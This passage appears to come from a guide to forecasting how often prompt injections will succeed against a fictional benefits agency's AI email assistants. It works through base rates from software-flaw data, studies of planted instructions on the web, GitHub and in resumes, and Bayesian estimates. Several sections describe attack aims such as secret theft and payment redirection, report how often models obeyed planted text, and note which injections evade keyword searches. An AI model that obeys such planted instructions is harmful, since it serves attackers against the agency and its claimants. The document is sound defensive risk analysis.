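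An attacker can also gain more from fooling an agent than from fooling a classifier. A fooled classifier gives a wrong label, which the attacker still has to turn into money, while an agent that can send messages or change records may complete the fraud itself. Email assistants are internal tools, but they read messages from outside. They may therefore be an exception to Raff and colleagues' view that attackers were less likely to target internal models that never dealt with customers.

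So by the sceptics' own reasoning, criminals have more cause to try prompt injection than they had to alter the pixels of an image. A case of a gang robbing an agency this way would fit the slogan that real attackers don't compute gradients. The sceptics are still right that plain phishing is cheap and that layers of ordinary security stop attacks that get past the model. Dziemian and colleagues, who are far from sceptical, also want designers to limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions.

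### Can a claim of insecurity be wrong?

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that a claim that a system is insecure can never be proved wrong. A single successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no number of years without one shows that it is secure, because an attack may still come. When a sceptic points out that nobody has attacked a system, the usual reply is that nobody has attacked it yet. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, but this does not refute someone who insists that the password will be guessed.

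Herley worried that if new attacks can always justify another defence and no experience can ever justify dropping one, precautions accumulate and nobody can say which are worth the money. He also criticised the assumption that attackers will do whatever they can, quoting a popular textbook's claim that they "can (and will) use any means they can". The benefits agency's head of security would be making the same assumption by citing EchoLeak as proof that an attack is coming.

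The claim that a measure "improves security" is also hard to test. If agencies that filter their AI assistants' mail suffer no fewer losses than agencies that don't, the filter might be useless. It might instead be a second line of defence that hasn't been needed yet, or attackers may have found an easier way in. Or the attack may be too rare for the difference to show. Herley calculated that if one user in a million falls victim each year, a test of any defence would probably have to follow millions of users for several years.

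A forecast can avoid this problem by specifying a period. Herley writes that a claim that something will happen cannot be falsified "unless an interval is specified". The director's question covers one year from launch, so a forecast that the attack will succeed in that time can turn out to be false. Adding the condition "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" would make the forecast unfalsifiable again, because if nothing happened the forecaster could say that the attackers weren't motivated enough.

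A deadline makes a prediction testable only if people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, as Herley assumes they do. If each successful attack has only a 0.027 probability of being reported, hearing of none would be weak evidence against a prediction of at least one successful injection among the 500 assistants over the next two years. A prediction of at least 100 is much easier to test, because if 100 independent attacks succeeded, the chance of hearing of none would be only about 6%. Better logging would make the prediction of at least one testable too.

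### Capability, opportunity and intent

For the benefits agency, EchoLeak and the contests establish only capability, one of the three things that make an actor a threat. People can divert assistants of this kind, so the analyst should not spend more time on whether it is possible. A few skilled participants produced a large share of the results in the 2025 contest, but others can copy a working template once it circulates.

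The published tests provide less evidence about opportunity. Strangers can write to the agency, but none of the tests combined its model, its permissions and its mail server's rules. The agency's own trial could provide the missing evidence if the testers knew no more than a stranger would.

The tests provide almost no evidence about intent. The contestants attacked because the organisers gave them permission and offered prizes, whereas a fraud gang would weigh the money from a redirected payment against the risk of prison and the ease of ordinary phishing. The analyst has to judge intent from what criminals do, such as the hidden instructions in the phishing email Barracuda reported, the gangs that beat government face checks, and how often attackers exploit newly published weaknesses in other kinds of software.

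## Taking base rates from better-recorded attacks

The analyst's search found no successful injection at any of the 500 assistants, but it would have missed about 97 of every 100 attacks. The true rate could therefore be zero or several attacks a year. To narrow that range, the analyst needs a starting figure from another source. Similarly, insurers who have no fire history for a new type of building start with the record of similar buildings and adjust for the differences.

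Analysts call the group of similar cases a reference class, and take the base rate from it.

### Closeness against quantity

The closest reference class for the agency's assistant would be email assistants at other benefits agencies, but there may be only a handful of those. The analyst could widen the class to all government assistants, then to every organisation's assistants, then to all software. Each step adds cases, but from systems less like the agency's.

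A base rate drawn from a few cases may be wrong by chance, and collecting more cases reduces that error. More cases do not make the rate for one kind of attack apply to a very different kind. A million records of attacks on web servers, for example, would not show how often fraudsters write to AI assistants.

A reference class is useful if its attackers reach their targets in a similar way to attackers of government AI systems and want similar things from them. Its records must also count both the attacks and the systems or messages exposed, using the same definition of an attack. No available class meets all these conditions. Software flaws have the best records, planted instructions involve the same method, and incidents at public bodies involve the same victims. The analyst should choose the classes before calculating any rates, because it is tempting to drop a class whose rate is inconvenient.

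### How often attackers use a published software flaw

CVE, a public catalogue that gives each published software flaw a number, held about 260,000 flaws in December 2024. People who study it ask how likely it is that anyone will use a flaw once it is public. Much the same question applies to EchoLeak.

Attacks have been observed on only a small share of published software flaws. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a NIST paper, cites a study that put the share at 5%. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) gives 6.4%, or 12,243 of the 192,035 flaws published by the end of 2022, and *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024) cites 2%. CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited had 1,228 entries in December 2024, about 0.5% of all published flaws.

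CISA's share is so low partly because it lists a flaw only if the flaw has a CVE number, affects technology that the US government or critical infrastructure uses, and has a fix or workaround. The security company VulnCheck applies wider rules, and its list had 4,599 flaws according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). An analyst who borrowed a single exploitation rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten before adjusting for AI.

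### Three ways to handle missing reports

Records of exploited software flaws may also be incomplete. A flaw missing from CISA's list has an unknown status, because attackers may have used it without CISA finding out. *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that a listing date does not show when exploitation began, so a year with many new entries may reflect older attacks.

Every day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each flaw a probability that somebody will observe an attempt to exploit it within the next 30 days. Its developers train the model on attack traffic that security companies see on their customers' networks. They tried including past exploitation as an input, but the model then gave low scores to nearly every flaw without a recorded attack, treating "unknown" as "safe" much as the programme manager does. They removed that input, so EPSS scores are too low for flaws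 that attackers have already used.

Mell and Spring's metric, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), looks back. It combines a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the chance that somebody has already observed an attack. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the scores at the start of successive 30-day periods, then

LEV = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…(1 − *s*ₙ)

with a smaller weight for a final period of less than 30 days. One flaw in a plugin for WordPress, the website software, never scored above 0.16 in 20 periods, and most of its scores were around 0.05. Its LEV was still 0.70, because small chances add up over 20 months.

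Adding the LEV values for many flaws gives the expected number that have been exploited. The result depends heavily on how long the flaws have been public.

| Flaws published since | Number of flaws | Share expected to have been exploited by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 66,125 | 1.5% |
| February 2022 | 94,440 | 4.7% |
| April 2021 | 112,754 | 8.7% |
| Any date | 273,979 | 14.6% |

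Older flaws have had longer to attract attackers, though their EPSS scores are less accurate and often missing. The 1.5% figure is arguably the better comparison for a new assistant, since nobody has had decades to attack the assistant.

Mell and Spring found several hundred flaws with an LEV close to 1, many of them missing from the lists of known exploited flaws that they tested. Some may be real omissions. Others may fall outside a list's scope, or may score high only because of failed attempts, which EPSS also counts. Mell and Spring say LEV's margin of error is unknown. LEV also estimates only observed exploitation, so it cannot correct for attacks that no company's sensors detected. That limits its value as a model for AI, because a hidden instruction in an email is ordinary text, and a sensor designed to detect known attack traffic would probably miss it.

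*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) criticizes EPSS. Fewer than 20% of the flaws on CISA's list had scored above 0.5 before CISA added them, and 22.4% had no score by then. This is a serious drawback for someone choosing which flaws to fix, but it does not show that the probabilities are wrong. If 10,000 flaws are each correctly scored at 1%, attackers will still exploit about 100 of them, all with low scores.

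### Attack code and AI products

The 5% average combines flaws that have public attack code with flaws that don't. Working code saves criminals effort, so the share of flaws exploited should be higher where it exists. The size of the difference depends on how common such code is. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of all flaws have public code but 50% of exploited flaws do. Then attackers exploit 25% of the flaws with code and just under 3% of the rest. Even a gap that large would not prove that publication caused the attacks, because researchers sometimes publish code after seeing criminals use a flaw.

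For prompt injection, the "code" may be a few sentences that anyone can copy, which is a reason to estimate above the average. But the supplier of an online assistant can fix a flaw for every customer at once, while customers often take months to update software they run themselves.

Attackers have begun to exploit the software around AI models. In 2026, CISA added at least four flaws in AI products to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. One was in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, as Paganini reported in August in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws* (2026). The other three were in LiteLLM, which passes requests from applications to language models. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities* and thenote.app's *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog* each describe one of these.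 eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the third, which CISA added on 2 September in a batch of seven. That batch also included flaws in Kestra and Starlette, which developers use in AI systems and in many other kinds of software, so the total depends on what counts as an AI product.

The Langflow flaw and the two LiteLLM flaws with published descriptions let an intruder run commands or database queries. They are conventional flaws, not prompt injections. CISA's rules make it hard for prompt injection to qualify for an entry, because a model's general tendency to obey hidden text has no complete fix. The entries also don't identify the victims or show whether the intruders wanted the AI system itself. They are evidence that criminals can profit from attacking AI infrastructure, but they don't belong in the analyst's count of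 attacks.

### From flaws to system-years

The 5% is the chance that anyone uses a given flaw, and a flaw counts once whether it has one victim or a million. To convert this figure into a rate per system, the analyst needs to know how many relevant flaws researchers publish in the product each year, and what share of the public bodies using the product suffer a successful attack when criminals exploit one.

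Neither number is known for email assistants. If researchers published four flaws a year, attackers used 5% of them, and each of those led to a successful attack on 5% of the public bodies with the product, the rate would be

4 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.01 successful attacks per system-year.

The estimate falls to 0.0006 if 1.5% of flaws are exploited and 1% of bodies are hit, and rises to about 0.12 if those shares are 14.6% and 20%. Only the exploitation shares (1.5% and 14.6%) come from data.

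### Instructions planted for AI systems to read

Researchers have also counted hidden instructions directly by searching public sources. Unlike counts of attacks on agencies, these searches don't depend on a victim noticing the instruction. But they count attempts whether or not they succeeded, and often include things that are not attempts at all.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The instructions came from only 285 hosts, because a site's owner can put the same one on every page.

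Their headline total is larger, at 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. It includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, where the researchers retrieved only records that matched a suspicious phrase. Those cases are useful for studying what people write, but they should not be counted in a rate for the 1.2 billion addresses. Nakibly and Babo (2026) seem to have overlooked this in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* when they put the web's rate at roughly 13 per million pages.

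The web figure is also a total at one point in time, not a yearly rate. Khodayari and colleagues looked for copies of the same pages from a year earlier, and 66% of the copies they found already contained an instruction. So at most about a third of the instructions on these pages had appeared within the year.

GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, is a closer match to a public agency's inbox. Anyone with an account can post a bug report, and the project's AI agent may read it, just as anyone can email the agency. Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from people but passes to AI agents. They confirmed that 2,281 items contained hidden text meant for an AI. Of these, 43 were attacks, or about one for every 3.3 million items examined.

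These attackers chose their targets. Of the 43 attacks, 19 targeted projects belonging to six well-known technology companies, and nine named tools or output fields specific to the project's agent, so the attacker had studied the agent first. The most common aim was to steal passwords or similar secrets, in 19 cases. Security researchers may have carried out some of the attacks, since six sent data to services that researchers often use for testing.

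### Most planted instructions are not attacks

Two thirds of the hidden text on GitHub came from projects coordinating their own agents. Other items were instructions for visiting agents to identify themselves or for a team's AI reviewer to write in Japanese. On the web, Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of instructions meant to keep AI companies from reusing personal or copyrighted material, or to expose automated visitors. The largest group was meant to make AI systems produce rubbish. Only 13 of the 15,387 were meant to extract secrets or a system's private instructions, the aims closest to a data leak at the benefits agency.

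An attack also succeeds only if the model follows the planted instruction. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of the web instructions to 13 models in four formats and asked each model to summarise the page. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs, while commercial models such as GPT followed it in 0.6% across all formats. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. It carried out none after the researchers removed the hidden comments.

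Neither test gives a success rate for the agency's assistant. Many of the web instructions were low-effort pranks, and a determined fraudster would try harder.

### What keyword searches find

Khodayari and colleagues found their cases by searching for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checking the matches. Such a search also matches many texts that only discuss prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo built a similar list of 3,721 phrases and tried it on a month of GitHub posts. After some automatic filtering, 123 matches remained, and 116 of them were false. The false matches included ordinary English, security reports that quoted attacks, and tests of software for detecting injections.

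Checking removes false matches but cannot recover cases the search missed. An attacker who writes in Portuguese, or who politely asks for something that sounds like a normal request, may use none of the search phrases. One GitHub attack was a feature request for a game bot, with a hidden addition that would secretly award the request's author a million points. A keyword search therefore tends to find the crudest attacks. It can also give a skewed picture of how attacks work. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions tried to override the model's task directly, but many of the search phrases were commands to do that.

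Nakibly and Babo searched for concealment instead of keywords, which introduces a different bias because it misses attacks in plain view. Their AI classifier was also inaccurate. Of the 1,019 items it labelled as attacks, people confirmed 32, and they found another 11 attacks among items it had given milder labels. Analysts should be wary of any count that nobody has checked by hand.

### Reports from Google and Unit 42

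Google searched several editions of Common Crawl and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published no totals, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Most of what Google found was crude, and the few attempts to steal data looked more like experiments than organised crime. Google still expected the attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI agents were becoming more valuable targets and attackers were automating their work.

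Data from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, look more threatening. Of the injections it detected, 14.2% were attempts to destroy data and 6.2% were attempts to make an unauthorised transaction. One pair of websites contained instructions for visiting agents to send $5,000 to the owner's PayPal account. These percentages are shares of detected injections, and they can't be converted into a rate per page without the number of pages Unit 42 scanned. They also need care because the article gives the share of attempts to fool AI content moderators as 9.5% in the text and 5.5% in a chart.

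Unit 42 wrote that attackers were "actively" weaponising the technique. Its leading example was a scam advertisement with 24 injection attempts on one page, all meant to get the ad past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against an ad-checking system in real use, so the analyst can cite the example as evidence of intent but not of success.

### People with something to gain

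Job applicants, like benefit claimants, send documents to an organisation that will make a decision about them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real resumes and found hidden text meant to sway automated screening in about 1% of them.

| Material searched | What the researchers counted | Approximate rate per million |
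|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Pages with any planted instruction | 8 |
| GitHub posts | Posts with any hidden text meant for an AI | 16 |
| GitHub posts | Posts with a hidden attack | 0.3 |
| Resumes | Resumes with hidden text meant to sway screening | 10,000 |

The rate for resumes is more than 30,000 times the rate for attacks on GitHub. Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. More than 90% of the hidden text in resumes contained no instruction, only material such as lists of skills in white text. Even if a tenth of the cases contained instructions, the rate would be about 1,000 per million, still thousands of times the GitHub rate. The applicants had an obvious motive, and white text takes no technical skill.

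Some claimants may well try the same thing. But most hidden requests to approve a claim would at worst distort a summary, and the analyst's definition doesn't count distorted summaries. The GitHub attacks are rarer but closer to what the director asked about, because many were attempts to steal secrets or make an agent misuse its permissions.

Suppose the agency's assistant reads a million outside messages a year, or about 4,000 each working day. At GitHub's rate, it would receive 0.3 attacks a year. If 0.6% of attacks succeeded, as with the commercial models in the web test, there would be about 0.002 successful attacks per system-year. If 19% succeeded, as with the small model in the GitHub test, there would be about 0.06. Neither figure accounts for defences outside the model.

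### Incidents at public bodies

Ordinary cyber incidents at public bodies involve the same kinds of victims as attacks on government AI systems, and often the same kinds of attackers. A gang that breaks into a caseworker's mailbox to redirect payments wants the same thing as one that plants instructions for the caseworker's AI assistant. The rate of these incidents also reflects factors that the web studies cannot capture, such as how well public bodies filter their mail and how much money criminals think they can make from attacking them.

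Official totals are a poor starting point for base rates. Under a law such as FISMA, the overall count is too broad and the count of "major" incidents is too narrow. Attacks that do no lasting damage can dominate counts that include attempts to knock websites offline. And a total for a whole government has no obvious link to system-years, since one department may have a single email system and another dozens.

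The analyst would do better to request one narrow figure, the number of public bodies at which an outsider took over a staff mailbox in the past year. If 200 bodies answer and six report a takeover, the rate is 6 ÷ 200 = 0.03 per body per year. This rate covers only takeovers that somebody noticed, but public bodies have had many years to learn the signs of a stolen mailbox, so they probably notice a larger share of takeovers than they would of injections.

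To convert the rate for mailboxes into a rate for assistants, the analyst has to judge how much less often criminals succeed with hidden instructions than with stolen passwords. The rate stays at 0.03 if they succeed equally often and falls to 0.001 if they succeed a thirtieth as often. The survey and the adjustment are both invented, but an agency could carry out such a survey in a few weeks.

### Adjusting for access, interest and time

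Attackers can reach the agency's assistant more easily than the targets in most of the software cases. Many software flaws are useful only to someone who can already reach a protected network, while the assistant reads mail from anyone. The base rate from the GitHub class needs little adjustment for access, because strangers can write to the agents there too. The rate from web pages needs more, because a site's owner has to wait for an agent to visit and usually cannot choose whose agent it will be.

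Attackers' interest is harder to judge and could change the rate more, because it depends largely on what the assistant has permission to do. GitHub attacks are concentrated on a few famous companies. If criminals focus on the largest benefits agencies in the same way, the average rate will be misleading, because most of the 500 assistants will face a much lower rate and a few will face a much higher one.

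Base rates describe the past, and attacks on AI are changing quickly. If malicious web injections kept growing by 32% every three months, they would triple in a year, since 1.32⁴ is about 3. But one quarter's growth is weak evidence that growth will continue at that rate, and Nakibly and Babo saw no clear trend in attacks on GitHub between June and September 2026. A larger share of attempts may also fail as models improve. The analyst could reasonably multiply a past rate by anything from one to three when forecasting the next year. The starting rate in the example does not include any growth.

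### A range and a starting rate

| Reference class | Low rate per system-year | High rate per system-year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published software flaws | 0.0006 | 0.12 | How many public bodies suffer when attackers use a flaw |
| Planted instructions | 0.002 | 0.06 | That attackers treat an inbox like GitHub |
| Incidents at public bodies | 0.001 | 0.03 | How injection compares with stealing a mailbox |

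The three ranges overlap, but this is not independent confirmation, because the same analyst invented the inputs for all of them. Someone with different views about criminals could move any of the ranges up or down by a factor of ten. Averaging the rows into a single number would hide that disagreement, so the analyst keeps a rounded range of 0.001 to 0.1.

The calculation still needs a starting rate, so the example uses **0.01 successful attacks per system-year**, or one a year for every 100 assistants. This is ten times the bottom of the range and a tenth of the top. The figure is illustrative and nobody has measured it, so an analyst assessing a real system should replace it with one based on that system's permissions, its mail and the attackers likely to want to exploit what it can do.

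## Combining the evidence into an estimate

The analyst at the invented benefits agency has three inputs to combine. The starting rate, taken from other kinds of attack, is 0.01 successful attacks per system-year. The search covered 1,000 system-years and found no successful attacks. The reporting probability, based on guesses about the four gates, is 0.027. The result depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

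### The rule of three

Finding zero attacks in 1,000 system-years is too little evidence to conclude that the attack rate is zero. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes how to estimate the number of records in a large collection that meet a criterion, notes that after an empty sample an interval of zero to zero "would claim a certainty the sample cannot support". An empty search does put an upper limit on the rate, though, because a high enough rate would almost certainly have produced at least one attack to find.

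Let *r* be the true rate of successful attacks per system-year and *n* the number of system-years searched, so that the expected number of attacks is *r* × *n*. If attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of there being none is e^(−*rn*), where e is about 2.718. The analyst looks for the rate at which an empty search would have had only a 5% chance:

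e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

Any higher rate would make an empty search even less likely, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the 95% level, and it would be 2.3 at the 90% level that *SignalCount* uses.

Medical researchers use the rule when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects, and how many patients they followed for how long. Counting system-years accounts for the number and duration, but not for thoroughness. To include thoroughness, let *q* be the reporting probability. The expected number of reports is then *r* × *q* × *n*, and the bound becomes 3/(*qn*). Astronomers make the same correction. *Limits on the Size and Orbit Distribution of Main Belt Comets* (2011) reports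 a search that found no asteroids behaving like comets, and multiplies the number of observations by the survey's "completeness", or sensitivity, to calculate the upper limit.

| Who is looking | Reporting probability | Effective system-years | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who hears of every attack | 1 | 1,000 | 0.003 |
| An insider who sees unpublished reports | 0.09 | 90 | 0.033 |
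| An analyst with only the public record | 0.027 | 27 | 0.11 |

On the public record alone, the analyst cannot rule out a rate of 0.11 successful attacks per system-year, or about 110 attacks on the 500 assistants in two years. Lowering that upper bound to 0.01 takes about 300 effective system-years. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) requires nearly the same number, 299 consecutive trials without an event, to conclude that a probability is below 1%. With a reporting probability of 0.027, the analyst would have to watch the same 500 assistants for about 22 years to accumulate 300 effective system-years.

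The calculation does not include what the analyst knew before searching, so the bound does not mean there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 0.11. Read that way, the comet paper's 90% limit would imply a 10% chance that such comets make up more than 23% of asteroids, which earlier surveys had already shown to be wrong.

### Two rival rates

Bayes' theorem combines earlier knowledge with new evidence. In the simplest version, the analyst considers only two possible rates, a high one of 0.02 and a low one of 0.001, and treats them as equally likely before the search.

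At the high rate, the 500 assistants would have suffered about 20 successful attacks in two years. With a reporting probability of 0.027, the expected number of public reports is 0.54, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.54), or 58%. At the low rate there would have been about one attack and 0.027 expected reports, and the chance of seeing none is 97%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, is

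e^(−0.54) ÷ e^(−0.027) = e^(−0.513) ≈ 0.60

The analyst multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio and gets 0.60 to 1. The probability of the high rate therefore falls from 50% to 0.60 ÷ 1.60, or 37%.

For an insider who has also heard of no attacks, the likelihood ratio is e^(−1.71), or 0.18, and the probability of the high rate falls to 15%. If every successful attack came to light, the ratio would be e^(−19), less than one in a hundred million, and the high rate would be almost ruled out. The programme manager, who takes the clean record as proof of safety, is reasoning as if every successful attack came to light.

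The starting odds affect the estimate as much as the lack of public reports does. Someone who was 80% sure of the high rate before the search should still be about 71% sure of it afterwards. But if the high rate were 0.1 instead of 0.02, finding no public reports would lower its probability from 50% to 6%.

### A spread of possible rates

The true rate could be something other than 0.02 or 0.001. A gamma distribution spreads the analyst's belief over all positive rates, and it is convenient because updating it takes only addition. It has two parameters, a shape *a* and a weight *b*, and its mean is *a*/*b*. The parameters work like the results of an imaginary earlier search that found *a* attacks in *b* system-years.

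| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Shape: imaginary attacks behind the starting rate | 0.5 |
| *b* | Weight: imaginary system-years behind the starting rate | 50 |
| *k* | Attacks the analyst has actually heard of | 0 |
| *n* | System-years searched | 1,000 |
| *q* | Reporting probability | 0.027 |

The starting mean is 0.5 ÷ 50 = 0.01, as the base rates suggested. To update it, the analyst adds the real attacks to the imaginary ones and the effective system-years to the imaginary ones:

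new mean = (*a* + *k*) ÷ (*b* + *qn*) = 0.5 ÷ (50 + 27) ≈ 0.0065

The lack of publicly reported incidents lowers the estimate by about a third. The estimate for the insider falls to 0.0036, and it would fall to about 0.0005 if all incidents were reported publicly and there were still none on record.

*Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) uses the same gamma method for power stations and other sources that can suddenly disconnect from an electricity grid. Some wind farms had no recorded failures in four years. A failure rate of zero would have removed them from the risk calculation, however much power they supplied. The gamma method gave them a small rate based mostly on prior assumptions, while a source with 53 recorded failures got a rate based mostly on its own record. The 500 assistants also have no recorded incidents, so their estimated rate likewise depends mostly on prior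 assumptions.

Risk engineers often choose a shape of 0.5, which allows for a wide range of rates, when they have a view about the average rate and little else. Before the search, the analyst in the example thinks the rate is as likely to be below 0.0045 as above it, and gives a 5% chance to rates above 0.038. After the search, the analyst gives the same 5% chance to rates above 0.025. But the starting distribution gives only about a 0.2% chance to rates above 0.1, the top of the range that the base rates suggested. An analyst who takes that end of the range seriously should choose a distribution with more weight there.

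No neutral choice of starting distribution avoids this problem. *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* observes that the choice has the most visible effect, and is most open to dispute, when events are rare. An analyst could treat every rate as equally plausible, though almost nobody who had looked at the base rates would think 50 attacks per system-year as plausible as 0.01. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* shows that this uniform starting distribution leads back to the rule of three, so the 95% bound would again be 0.11. The mean would be 1 ÷ 27, or 0.037, nearly six times the estimate in the example.

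For the director's single assistant, a mean rate of 0.0065 gives about a 0.6% chance of a successful attack in the coming year. For a minister responsible for all 500, the expected number of successful attacks is about three (500 × 0.0065). Averaging over the whole distribution of possible rates, the chance of at least one is 1 − √(77 ÷ 577), or about 63%. Treating the mean rate as certain would give 96%, which is too high because the rate might well be much lower.

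### When attacks come together

These calculations assume that all 500 assistants are attacked at the same constant rate, that one attack does not make another more likely, and that each attack becomes public independently of the others. A single campaign against a supplier shared by many agencies would violate the last two assumptions.

Suppose attacks come only in campaigns, each of which succeeds against 20 assistants built on the same product. The high rate of 0.02 still means an average of 20 successful attacks in two years, but these now come from an average of one campaign, and there is a 37% chance that no campaign happened in that time. If every attack became known, an empty record would lower the probability of the high rate from 50% to only about 28%, whereas the earlier calculation lowered it almost to zero. The 1,000 system-years provide only as much evidence as 50 would if attacks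 were independent, because the analyst has observed only a few opportunities for a campaign.

Reporting may be clustered too. If the supplier holds all the logs, it may either disclose the whole campaign or keep quiet. With the same 0.027 chance of disclosure, public silence then lowers the probability of the high rate from 50% to 49%. If the 20 agencies keep their own logs, any one of them could reveal the campaign. The chance that at least one does is about 42%, and silence then lowers the probability of the high rate from 50% to 40%.

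The analyst should therefore find out how many suppliers provide the 500 assistants. If there are five, two years of observation amount to ten supplier-years. By the rule of three, even a record with no campaigns would be compatible with a rate as high as 0.3 per supplier per year. The analyst can still use the gamma estimate of 0.0065 as an average for one assistant, but should give it less weight and should not use it to predict how many agencies attacks would affect in a bad year.

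### Which inputs matter most

The one-at-a-time test that the analyst ran on the four gates, known as sensitivity analysis, also works for the whole estimate.

| Input | Range tried | Estimated rate after public silence | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.00095 to 0.016 | 16 |
| Reporting probability | 0.002 to 0.17 | 0.0096 to 0.0023 | 4 |
| Weight given to the starting rate | 10 to 250 system-years | 0.0027 to 0.0090 | 3 |
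| Growth in attacks over the next year | None to threefold | 0.0065 to 0.019 | 3 |
| System-years searched | 500 to 2,000 | 0.0079 to 0.0048 | 1.6 |

The starting rate has by far the largest effect on the estimate. The first row keeps the shape at 0.5, so a higher starting rate carries less weight against the evidence. If the weight stays at 50 system-years instead, the estimate ranges from 0.00065 to 0.065, a factor of 100. Finding more assistants to include in the search would be a poor use of the analyst's time, because going from 500 to 2,000 system-years changes the estimate by less than a factor of two.

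Changing one input at a time also understates the uncertainty, because several could be wrong at once. A starting rate of 0.1 with the lowest reporting probability gives an estimate of 0.07, and a starting rate of 0.001 with the highest reporting probability gives about 0.0007. The analyst's central estimate lies between them, roughly a factor of ten from each.

Better reporting would resolve much of the disagreement about the starting rate. If every successful attack were reported and the search still found none, someone who started at 0.1 would end at 0.0005, and someone who started at 0.001 would end at 0.0003. With only the public record, their estimates still differ by a factor of 16. Agencies would improve the estimate more by keeping and reading their AI assistants' logs than by paying for another study of base rates.

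### Competing hypotheses

Many analysts prefer to combine evidence without assigning numbers to it. The best-known way to do this is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA designed to stop analysts from collecting support for the explanation they already prefer. The US and British governments include it in their handbooks for analysts.

The method has eight steps. Analysts list all the plausible hypotheses, list the evidence and any significant absence of evidence, and record in a matrix how well each item fits each hypothesis. They then remove the items that fit every hypothesis equally well and tentatively choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Finally, they check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, and name future events that would show the conclusion to be wrong.

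For the benefits agency, a small matrix might look like this.

| Evidence | Criminals seldom try | They try often but mostly fail | They often succeed unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public report of a success | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| A phishing email with hidden AI instructions | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Testers repeatedly diverted similar assistants | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
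| Ordinary phishing is cheap and still works | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

The first row fits every hypothesis, so the analyst would delete it. This is reasonable for weak evidence, though it discards a likelihood ratio of 0.60 that the numerical method would have used. Of the remaining items, one counts against the first hypothesis, two against the second and one against the third. The first and third hypotheses are tied, and they would lead the director to opposite decisions. The matrix does help the analyst see that the next step is to check the assistants' logs, which would show whether attempts are rare, blocked or successful.

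The method also departs from Bayes' theorem when some hypotheses start out much more probable than others (Dhami et al., 2019), which matters a great deal for rare events. If the high rate of 0.02 had started with a probability of 10% instead of 50%, public silence would have lowered that probability to 6%. A matrix would look the same in both cases because it has no place for starting probabilities. It also doesn't distinguish well between a strong objection and a weak one.

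Heuer's own account, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls the method "a surprisingly effective, proven process", and some early evidence supported that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes a January 2000 comparison in which Robert Folker, an air force sergeant, found that the method had a significant advantage over less formal approaches.

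Later experiments have mostly been disappointing. In one trial, half of a group of 50 intelligence analysts were trained in the method and used it to judge which of four tribes a detained man belonged to (summarised in Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024, *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*). The trained analysts were no more accurate than the others, and their judgements were less consistent. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, because the man could belong to only one tribe, but the totals averaged 154% among the untrained analysts and 177% among the trained ones. The comparison was imperfect, because 80% of the untrained group drew up a similar matrix unprompted, and most of the trained group ignored the rule about counting only the evidence against each hypothesis.

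Dhami and colleagues also tested the layout of the matrix on 161 university staff and students. The matrix reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports a preferred answer, when hypotheses were in rows, but not in the standard layout, which puts hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows. In a second study, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts did not show the bias that Heuer designed the method to correct.

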